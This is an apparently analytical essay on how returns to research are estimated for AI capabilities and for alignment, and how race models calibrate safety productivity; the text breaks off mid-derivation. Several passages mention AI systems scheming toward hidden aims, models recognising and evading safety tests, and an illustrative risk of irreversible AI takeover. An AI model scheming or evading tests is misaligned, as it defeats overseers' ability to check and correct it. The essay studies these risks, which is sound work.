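# Estimating Returns to Alignment Research for Race Models

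## What race models need to know about alignment research

A race model is a formal model of AI development in which the outcome depends on whether progress in making AI systems safe keeps up with progress in making them capable. Economists, philosophers and forecasting groups build such models to compare policies, for example by estimating how much a pause would help or what share of a company's computing power should go to safety. These models need a rate of progress for both capabilities and safety. Researchers can use historical data to estimate the returns to research effort in AI software, which gives them a parameter for capabilities, but they mostly rely on judgment for safety.

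### Two kinds of research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attributes its gains to more computing power, or "compute", and better software. Software here covers everything except the hardware, including network architectures, training methods, data, and the scaffolding that lets a model use tools. Some software gains let a new system do what an old one did with less compute, and others let it do things the old one could not do at all. The two kinds overlap, since a developer who learns to train a model with less compute will often use the compute saved to train a bigger one. But the first kind is much easier to measure, because researchers can track software efficiency, meaning how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance,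 from year to year.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. It is part of safety research, a category in which Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing and evaluation. This matters when estimating a race model's parameters, because "safety compute" and a dataset of alignment papers cover different activities. Alignment research also overlaps with capabilities research. Forethought lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of tuning a language model towards a role such as helpful assistant, among the biggest software advances in these models, and alignment researchers did much to develop it.

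Capabilities and alignment research also call for different evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts showing that a system can do something with showing what it cannot be made to do. Capabilities researchers need to show the first, and one good demonstration can be strong evidence. Alignment researchers need to show the second, even for hostile users and conditions that no test covered. A score of 99.9 percent is therefore good news for a capabilities researcher, but an alignment researcher still needs to know what happens in the other 0.1 percent of cases.

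These activities have become a race, rather than two branches of one field, largely because AI systems have started to do the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They add that tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects at around mid-2028. If something like that happens, there will be a takeoff period between AI that automates AI research and AI far beyond human experts. The usual markers for its start and end come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Gan starts the period at the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and ends it at top-expert-dominating AI, which outdoes the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.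 The AI Futures Project, which built the model, estimates that getting from one to the other would take 18 months at full speed.

The simplest race model has two lines on one scale. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The first line is a developer's capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built or deployed. The second is its safety range, the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. General AI research raises the frontier, and technical safety research raises the safety range. Development stays safe as long as the frontier is within the safety range.

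Economists tend to replace the second line with a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses Gan's takeoff model, compute powers the research, capability makes the research more productive, and safety knowledge lowers the hazard. Safety knowledge is a stock of usable methods and findings, so what a lab learns this month also protects the models it trains next year. The hazard consists of state hazard, which builds up with every month that a model is in use, and step hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

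A lab that slows down makes the same capability gains over more months, so it takes on more state hazard and the same step hazard. The delay reduces total risk only if researchers use the extra months to develop protection. Safety productivity is the amount of protection they produce per unit of effort, and the case for or against slowing down depends heavily on it.

### The research production function

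A research production function is an equation that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new progress. The version in most work on AI goes back to the growth theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Here it is as it appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI:

$$\frac{d \ln A}{dt} = \theta \, A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

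$A$ is the quality of the software, which in practice usually means its efficiency. The left side is the proportional growth rate of $A$, so a value of 0.1 per month means growth of roughly 10 percent a month. $E$ is research effort, whether by people or by AI systems doing the work of people. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall speed.

Of the other two symbols, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for having many researchers work at once, since they duplicate one another's work and lose time to coordination. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no penalty; at $\lambda = 0.5$ a field needs four times the researchers to go twice as fast. $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, an effect also called fishing out. At $\beta = 1$, once software has doubled in quality, the same team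 makes proportional gains half as fast as before.

The returns to research are the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$. Solving the equation shows that $A^{\beta}$ grows in proportion to cumulative research effort, discounted for crowding. If effort grows at a steady percentage rate, $A$ doubles $r$ times for each doubling of cumulative effort. If effort stays flat, crowding doesn't worsen, and $A$ doubles $1/\beta$ times instead. At $r = 2$, one doubling of cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, while at $r = 0.5$, cumulative effort must quadruple to double efficiency once. When software efficiency and effort both grow steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so measuring both is enough to estimate $r$.

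While humans do the research, $r$ mostly tells a company how fast it must hire to keep up its pace. Much more hangs on it once AI does the research. Epoch AI's way of showing this is to set $E = cA$, where $c$ is a fixed stock of compute: if the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. The equation then becomes

$$\frac{d \ln A}{dt} = \theta \, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

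and the sign of the exponent decides everything. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is to say if $r$ is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress speeds up. At exactly 1 the rate stays constant. Below 1 it falls.

Forethought illustrates this with papers instead of calculus. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two AIs then need three months, the four AIs need four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner than the last. The value of $r$ is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

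Progress can still be fast when $r$ is below 1. With an $r$ of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Forethought's arithmetic gives a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year. A race model therefore needs the value of $r$ and the starting speed, not just whether $r$ is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty.

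The threshold at 1 is also less firm than the algebra suggests. Setting $E = cA$ treats research as pure thinking, and Epoch AI warns that software researchers need compute for experiments too, perhaps in amounts that better software does little to reduce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the bad case, in which extra labour is a poor substitute for experiments. There, in the notation above, runaway progress requires a negative $\beta$, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. A newer qualification comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where efficiency gains and capability gains each have their own returns and both must exceed 1. And Ord points out that the accelerating branch of the equation sends $A$ to infinity by a fixed date. He doubts that anyone in the field believes this will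 happen. The equation may fit well for a stretch and then stop fitting. (His paper also holds a trap for anyone comparing numbers: his $r$ is $1 + \lambda - \beta$. It exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases as $\lambda/\beta$ but is otherwise a different quantity.)

### A toy race

The numbers in this example are invented. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and researchers must halve the danger four times, to a sixteenth of its initial level, for the AI at the end to be acceptably safe.

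If a halving takes three months, they finish in month 12, half a year early. If it takes six months, they finish in month 24, half a year late. The path of capabilities and the deadline are the same in both cases, and only safety productivity differs. To finish in time, they need each halving to take no more than four and a half months, and nobody in the story or outside it knows whether it will. Gan's far more careful scenario has the same structure, with 5.8 halvings that take at least 2.9 months each, but it rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he calls the productivity of safety research "one number that nobody knows".

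A steady pace is also an assumption. Safety ideas may get harder to find, as ideas in other fields do, or better AI assistants may shorten each halving. In the table, progress slows by half at each step in the third race and speeds up by a quarter in the fourth.

| Invented race | Months for each halving | Total | Against an 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, fast | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | in time |
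| Steady, slow | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | late |
| Fast start, then slowing | 3, 4.5, 6.8, 10.1 | 24.4 | late |
| Slow start, then speeding up | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | 16.4 | in time |

The third race is lost even though it starts at the pace that won the first. So even a perfect measurement of how productive safety research is today would not be enough to predict the outcome. A modeller also has to know how that productivity changes as effort and knowledge accumulate, which $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $r$ describe for capabilities research.

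The 18 months are not independent of all this, because the same AI labour can work on both problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a programme in which many copies of each AI generation, together with human researchers, do the alignment research for the next generation. Their final product is a probability that the next generation is not scheming, that is, not secretly working towards aims of its own. (The plan requires that the first generation is not scheming either.)

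Suppose something doubles the pace of capabilities and cuts the toy takeoff to nine months. If the cause is AI labour that speeds up safety research equally, halving the danger takes six weeks instead of three months, so four halvings take six months and safety still arrives in time. If the cause is instead money that companies moved into capabilities, or software ideas that turned out to be easy to find, each halving still takes three months and safety arrives in month 12, three months late. *Against racing to AGI* argues for this second case: if the pace doubles, each generation of AI is available for safety research for only half as long before its successor replaces it, and fierce competition also draws labour away from safety. Which case applies depends on how much research labour it takes to halve the danger compared with how much it takes to advance capabilities, and measurements exist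 only for the second.

Nothing in the production function is specific to software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same equation to describe technology across the whole economy, and economists have estimated returns to research for computer hardware and crop yields. One could write the equation for alignment by letting $A$ be safety knowledge and $E$ be alignment researchers, both human and AI. Estimating $r$ would then require a way to measure research effort and a way to tell when safety knowledge has doubled. Software has rough but usable measures of both. Can we get an estimate of $r$ for alignment that is as well grounded as the one we already have for capabilities?

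## How returns to research are measured in AI software

To estimate $r$ for capabilities, researchers fix a level of performance and record how much computation developers needed to reach it each year, which measures software efficiency. They choose a second series to represent research effort, then fit the research production function to both series. The steps are fairly uncontroversial, but several require a choice that can change $r$ by a factor of two or more.

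### A fixed target

The target has to stay the same for years while the resources needed to reach it fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as a simple example. The training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore grew by an average of about 2.5 times a year, doubling roughly every nine months.

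The measured rate of progress in AI software depends a lot on the type of system and what is measured. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every four to six months for translation systems and every 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota, though over much shorter periods. For language models, Epoch AI researchers estimate a doubling time of eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14. Forethought considers this rate too slow because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The cost of running a language model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought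 chooses a doubling time of about six months, between the eight-month and 3.6-month figures.

Chess programs offer the cleanest measurements of returns to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies Stockfish, an open-source program whose developers measure how much playing strength new versions gain. Extra thinking time also makes Stockfish stronger, at a known rate, so any improvement can be converted into the extra computation that would have had the same effect. By this conversion, a gain of about 99 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, counts as one doubling of efficiency.

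Software progress is much harder to measure for language models. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, describes two methods. In the simpler one, a researcher picks a benchmark score, finds models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fits a trend line to them. Often only a handful of models are available, and some trend lines imply gains of 30,000 times a year. The other method uses a statistical model to relate compute, capability and release date for many models at once. Ho used this method in an earlier paper, which assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

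Published estimates of software progress in pretraining, the main training phase, range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Ho's best guess for all of training is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Better statistics would help only to a limited extent, because labs often keep their training compute secret and most benchmarks saturate too early to measure a long trend.

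### An effort series

Nobody records research effort directly either, so each study needs a proxy. For most fields, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of publications. A paper counted towards computer vision if OpenAlex had tagged it with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". For Stockfish, they used the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes to the program. Economists who study the whole American economy have divided spending on intellectual property by the wages of educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire.

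Cunningham and colleagues count three inputs: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running the AI systems that now do part of the research. They weight the growth rate of each input by its share of research spending. The idea is that a lab that spends its money well keeps moving it to whichever input adds the most progress per dollar, until the last dollar buys the same amount of progress everywhere. An input's share of the budget then tells you how much effort rises, in percent, when the lab adds 1 percent more of that input. (Labs may not spend their money this well, in which case the shares still show what the lab believes.)

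Total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training a model. If staff growth of 2.5-fold gets a third of the weight and computing growth gets two-thirds, research effort grows roughly threefold a year. The weights are a guess, since labs don't publish how they divide their research budgets.

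### From two growth rates to $r$

With both series in hand, the simplest estimate takes one line of algebra. Write $g_A$ for the growth rate of efficiency and $g_E$ for the growth rate of effort. The production function is $g_A = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln g_A = \ln \theta - \beta \ln A + \lambda \ln E$$

and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{1}{g_A}\frac{d g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_E - \beta g_A$$

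Under steady growth $g_A$ does not change, so the left side is zero and

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

In the steady state, the drag from harder ideas, $\beta g_A$, exactly cancels the push from growing effort, $\lambda g_E$.

Computer vision makes a good worked example. Training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so $g_A = \ln 2 / 0.75$, or 0.92 a year. Erdil and colleagues' published ratio for the field implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, which makes $g_E$ about 0.64. Dividing 0.92 by 0.64 gives roughly 1.45. In the time it took the field to double its authors, efficiency doubled almost one and a half times. (One can skip the logarithms and divide the doubling times the other way up, 13 by 9.)

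### Why steady growth hides $\lambda$ and $\beta$

When growth is steady, data can identify only the ratio $r$, not $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. For example, if effort and efficiency both triple every year in two fields, $r$ is 1 in both. But $\lambda$ and $\beta$ could both be 1 in one field and both be 0.3 in the other. With a suitable $\theta$ in each, their histories would be identical, and no statistical method could tell them apart.

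If AI labour raises research effort tenfold overnight, progress becomes ten times as fast in the field with $\lambda = 1$ but only about twice as fast in the field with $\lambda = 0.3$, because $10^{0.3}$ is about 2. If a policy instead freezes effort at its current level, each doubling of cumulative effort produces one doubling of efficiency in the field with $\beta = 1$ and 3.3 doublings in the field with $\beta = 0.3$. Race models are built largely to study situations like these, where effort departs from its past trend, so $r$ alone is not enough to model them.

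In real data the two series never grow exactly in step, but they often come close. In the American economy, the number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues treat a sample of $n$ points with correlation $\rho$ as equivalent to $n(1-\rho^2)$ uncorrelated points for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$. By this rule, about 67 years of American data are equivalent to about three uncorrelated points.

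The estimates for computer vision have the same problem. The 90 percent interval for $r$ runs from 0.82 to 2.42, a factor of three. The intervals for $\lambda$ (0.29 to 6.0) and $\beta$ (0.22 to 4.1) each span a factor of about 20.

### The estimates of 2024

Erdil and colleagues started with the growth-rate ratio. Where they had enough data, they then added random noise to the production function and looked for the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ that made the observed history most likely. The table compares their preferred estimates with the simple ratios. In the software rows, reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and sample efficiency is how little practice it needs. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Linear programming finds the best plan under linear constraints.

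| Field | $g_A/g_E$ | Preferred $r$ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, sample efficiency | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| US productivity | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if $\lambda$ is positive |

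Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of tests. The simple ratio is nevertheless least accurate there, at almost three times the preferred value, probably because Stockfish was improving faster than its long-run pace. With the fitted $r$ of 0.83 and tests growing 23 percent a year, efficiency growth should settle at about 19 percent a year. Stockfish was improving at 55 percent, helped by a jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Dividing the growth rates during such a period overstates the returns to research.

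For each of the middle four rows, the researchers had only one efficiency figure, an average growth rate over several years. They started from a deliberately vague prior for $r$, centred on 1 with a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that figure. The resulting intervals are much narrower than the prior, which surprised them somewhat. But the intervals assume that the equation fits the field, which one data point can't test.

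The US row is doubtful for a different reason. When Erdil and colleagues tested whether research effort affected productivity, they could not rule out that $\lambda$ was zero. The $r$ of 0.25 is therefore believable only if one already thinks that researchers drive productivity growth and that this series counts the right researchers. The same test on chess found an effect ($p = 0.004$), but allowing for it improved the model's predictions on held-out data only slightly.

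In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess and calls the result weak evidence against runaway progress. It describes the medians above 1 in the other software fields as statistically insignificant, which is fair for three of them, but the SAT-solver interval lies entirely above 1. The more serious caveat is that the feedback loop in the first section needs software that reduces the compute required to *run* AI researchers, while $A$ measures the compute required for training in vision and the amount of practice required in reinforcement learning.

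### Language models and the newer estimates

The 2024 paper has no estimate for language models, the systems that matter most here. In 2025, Forethought argued that $r$ is above 1, relying on the vision estimate and a report that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI found values for language models at least as high. To include capability gains, Forethought proposes counting a new capability as a doubling if it raises the AI's total intellectual output as much as doubling its efficiency would. Capability gains have probably mattered more than efficiency gains, so leaving them out biases $r$ downwards. That seems right to me, but no one has a data series for capability gains.

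The newest estimate of returns, from Cunningham and colleagues, is about 1. They use a 2024 estimate that pretraining efficiency triples each year, and they calculate from the staff and compute figures above that research effort also triples, which gives $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$. Counting only staff, which grew 2.5-fold, would have given 1.2, so including compute as an input lowers the estimate.

That 1 is uncertain because it depends on the threefold figure, which Ho notes that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, consider too low. The next table repeats the division for efficiency gains across Ho's range and for two rates of effort growth.

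| Efficiency gain per year | $r$ if effort doubles yearly | $r$ if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 50 times | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Assuming a tripling of effort, Ho's best guess gives an $r$ of 2.1, and the low end of his interval gives 0.6. In the simple feedback loop, progress accelerates into an explosion at the higher value and slows down at the lower one.

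The choice of $r$ also affects the paper's main conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating by itself. If $r$ is 1, the threshold is 15 percent. Anthropic engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point over the past two years, so the condition fails. If $r$ is 2.1, the threshold is about 7 percent and the condition holds. This isn't evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. When Cunningham and Whitfill introduced the work in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

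Estimates for the present are also a problem because the formula $g_A/g_E$ holds only under steady growth. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, and effort that jumps like this is no longer growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by leaving AI labour out, arguing that it was still a small part of spending and that their efficiency figure dates from 2024 anyway. Their $r$ therefore describes research before AI systems did much of it.

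### Weak points

Counting authors treats a graduate student's first paper and a senior researcher's tenth as the same amount of work. It also requires deciding who belongs to the field. The computer vision count implies that the number of authors grew about 600-fold in ten years, mainly because hardly anyone worked on deep learning for vision in 2012. A broader count would have started larger and grown more slowly. If it had grown half as fast, $r$ would be 2.9 instead of 1.45. Staff counts have a similar problem, since a lab's headcount includes salespeople and lawyers.

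Research outside a field also contributes to its progress. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. They gave up because they did not know how to build a research series that covered everything that made light cheaper, including better electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Stockfish's jump in 2020 is a smaller example. The neural network its developers added drew on years of machine-learning research, none of which appears in the count of chess tests. A study that misses outside effort attributes the progress to the field's own researchers, and its estimate of $r$ is too high if the outside effort was growing faster than theirs.

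Compute is an input to research and is also needed for the results to be useful. As an input, it creates the bottleneck problem described in the first section. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in relative prices to estimate how well labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

The other role of compute undermines the efficiency series. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If the trend continues, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at $10^{23}$. On this account, most of the measured progress came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance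 between model size and training data. The benefits of these two changes would have grown as labs built bigger models, so $A$ could have kept rising without a steady supply of new ideas.

The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so I wouldn't lean on the 20,000.

Still, if the pattern is real, a freeze on compute would slow the growth of $A$ even with effort unchanged, and an $r$ fitted to years of rapid scaling would overstate what researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the labs were scaling up, and that researchers with fixed compute might look for and find a different kind of improvement.

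Better data may explain much of the rest. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Labs spend billions on data, and the effort series above exclude that spending.

Progress may also increase research effort, because people move into a field when it looks promising. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that changes effort and affects progress only through effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish and found nothing suitable.

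### Experiments that would help

Most of these problems arise because the estimates rely on historical data rather than experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly assign researchers and experimental compute to teams. In the production function, if two teams start from the same software and differ only in effort, the ratio of their rates of progress should be the effort ratio raised to the power $\lambda$. If teams with twice the researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast, $\lambda$ is $\log_2 1.5$, or about 0.58. With an $r$ of 1 from the growth rates, $\beta$ must also be 0.58, so the two parameters can be estimated separately. Giving some teams twice the researchers, some twice the compute and some twice as much of both would also show how far compute limits labour.

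A team-level experiment misses duplication between teams, so it would probably overstate $\lambda$ for a whole field. The main obstacle, though, is cost. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option is for labs to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

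METR measured what AI agents achieve per dollar on a public challenge to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour cost roughly \$2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, according to interviews. The agents made their first gains cheaply, then plateaued after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that returns to AI research labour diminish quickly, though the agents' results come from a single run.

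Closing other gaps depends more on labs disclosing data than on new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend running AI systems for research. They ask labs to publish this figure, along with the training compute of models since 2024, staff numbers split by role and seniority, and total research spending with a matching price index. Ho would like the Transformer comparison repeated at much larger scales, with better data and later-stage training included.

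### What the method needs

Anyone who wants to repeat the procedure in another field, alignment included, needs four things:

1. **A fixed target.** The level of performance must mean the same thing in every year of the series. GPT-2's accuracy and a chess rating both qualify. A benchmark that saturates after 18 months does not, and neither does one that developers learn to game.
2. **A cost series.** For each year, someone must know the least it cost to reach the target, in a unit that doesn't change. Four measurements are the bare minimum for fitting $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\theta$, and noise in the data raises the number.
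3. **An effort series.** It must cover the people, compute and AI labour that produced the progress, including work in neighbouring fields, and cover the same years as the cost series.
4. **Variation in effort.** Steady growth in both series is enough for $r$. To get $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, effort has to speed up, slow down or jump for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going, or an experimenter has to make it do so.

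## Where existing models get their safety numbers

Economists have built race models without data of this kind. Each model needs an equation for how much safety effort reduces danger, and so far the numbers in these equations have been the modellers' judgments. Some are given with a wide range, which makes it clear that they are guesses. Others are calibrated and reported to two or three significant figures, which makes it less obvious that they are guesses too.

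### What $r$ leaves out

Even if someone estimated $r$ for safety research and compared it with the $r$ for software, the race model would still lack most of what it needs. $r$ counts doublings, which is informative for software because doubling efficiency means doing the same work on half the chips, whatever the starting point.

The effect of doubling safety knowledge depends on how much a field already has. In Gan's takeoff model, a stock of safety knowledge $S$ multiplies the hazard by $e^{-S}$, so adding $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) to $S$ halves the hazard. Suppose two hypothetical fields both have an $r$ of 1, meaning that $S$ doubles when cumulative effort doubles. In the first, $S$ is 0.01, so research so far has cut the hazard by 1 percent. In the second, $S$ is 0.69, so research has cut it by half. If both fields double their cumulative effort, the total reduction rises to 2 percent in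 the first and 75 percent in the second.

Output is better defined as the protection factor $e^{S}$, the factor by which the danger has shrunk. Each doubling of output then halves the danger, and $r$ is the number of halvings per doubling of cumulative effort. But you can't work out from $r$ when the first halving arrives. The same is true for software, but there the speed has been roughly measured, and Ho's interval for efficiency growth implies a doubling every two to 12 months. For safety, the corresponding speed is safety productivity, which has units such as halvings per month of research, so no dimensionless number such as $r$ can determine it.

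To predict what happens when a lab moves a tenth of its chips into safety research, a modeller also needs to know how progress responds to extra effort. This is $\lambda$ in the production function, and it can't be separated from $r$ when growth has been steady. Safety knowledge can also lose value as models change, and the software equation has no term for this. A method for reading one generation's internal workings may fail on the next, and a test that catches a weak model misbehaving may be useless against one that recognises the test.

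### How much protection effort buys

The simplest equation with a level in it comes from Charles Jones, the economist whose growth theory lies behind the research production function. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, lets a representative person split income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a period of $T$ years, ten in the baseline, a one-time risk of extinction arrives. Its size depends on the spending:

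$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x}$$

Here $x$ is spending per person and $N$ is the number of people. The parameter $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, 1 percent in the baseline, and $\varphi$ is the largest fraction of that risk that spending can remove, set at one half. Even unlimited spending leaves a risk of $(1-\varphi)\delta_0$.

Safety productivity sits in $\alpha$. Since few people have intuitions about $\alpha$, Jones sets it by asking a question. If the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem, what fraction of the removable risk would disappear? He calls the answer $\xi$, and his baseline is 0.5. (The conversion is $\alpha N = -T\ln(1-\xi)$.)

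At 0.5, spending a year's worth of GDP halves the remaining removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' worth of GDP in total. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The sum is so large because American agencies value a life at around \$10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth \$100,000 to each person, which is more than the GDP per head of \$85,000. Jones reaches this result without counting future generations.

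The next table shows how the answer changes with $\xi$. The middle three rows are Jones's. The first and last are new calculations using his equation and his other baseline values.

| $\xi$ | Best spending, percent of GDP a year | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 15 percent |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 67 percent |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 87 percent |
| 0.99 | 6.9 | 96 percent |

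The best level of spending rises and then falls as $\xi$ increases. Below a $\xi$ of about 0.15, money has so little effect that the best policy is to spend nothing. If money works extremely well, a small amount achieves most of the benefit. Between 0.3 and 0.9, the best spending stays between roughly 10 and 16 percent of GDP, so a fairly rough estimate of $\xi$ is enough to answer Jones's own question. A race model needs a better estimate because its outcome depends on the last column.

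Jones offers no evidence for 0.5, which is roughly the middle of the range he considers. In his simulations he draws $\xi$ uniformly from 0 to 0.99. He also draws the size of the risk, the removable share, the value of life and the length of the period uniformly. Over 10 million runs, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent. In most of the zero runs, the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Someone who thought safety research was mostly ineffective would give low values of $\xi$ more weight and get more runs with zero spending.

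The economist Danial Lashkari responded to Jones's paper at the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2025, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He admired the paper and its transparency, and urged colleagues not to drop important problems for lack of data, but he questioned nearly every input. Jones draws a parallel with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent and cost the United States about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity. Lashkari pointed out that everyone knew what the investment was in the pandemic, whereas it is much less clear what it would be for AI. It is hard to estimate $\xi$, the fraction of the risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, without knowing what the money would buy.

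Lashkari also doubted that one can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, since most published proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) handles this overlap with an assumption. It projects the effect of a rule that reserves 25 percent of compute for safety research, and assumes that this research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent directly on capabilities.

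His other objections concern probability. Expert forecasts of catastrophe may suffer from framing effects and overconfidence, and a planner who distrusts them might prefer to prepare for the worst plausible case. This is an argument for spending more if the doubt concerns the size of the risk. But if the doubt concerns productivity and the planner cannot rule out a $\xi$ of zero, then money does nothing in the worst case, and preparing for that case means spending nothing.

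### Working backwards from two risk judgments

Gan sets his level by working backward from two statements about risk to how productive safety research would have to be for both to hold.

The statements come from the same post by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it, which it calls safety-case-based pacing. "For the sake of example", it imagines the assessors concluding that a full-speed takeoff of 18 months carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In this example, the cap lowers the risk to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

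To estimate a productivity from this, Gan treats the arrangement as a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff period. During the pause, capabilities and compute stay fixed while safety research continues at its usual 5 percent of compute. Afterwards the lab follows the path it would have followed anyway. The pause is Gan's addition, which he labels a modelling assumption.

The rest is algebra. First convert each probability $P$ to a cumulative hazard, $-\ln(1-P)$, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and a 40 percent risk is 0.511. The pause has to shrink the first to the second. If a month of research adds $\sigma$ to safety knowledge, 12 months multiply all later hazard by $e^{-12\sigma}$. Ignoring any danger during the pause itself,

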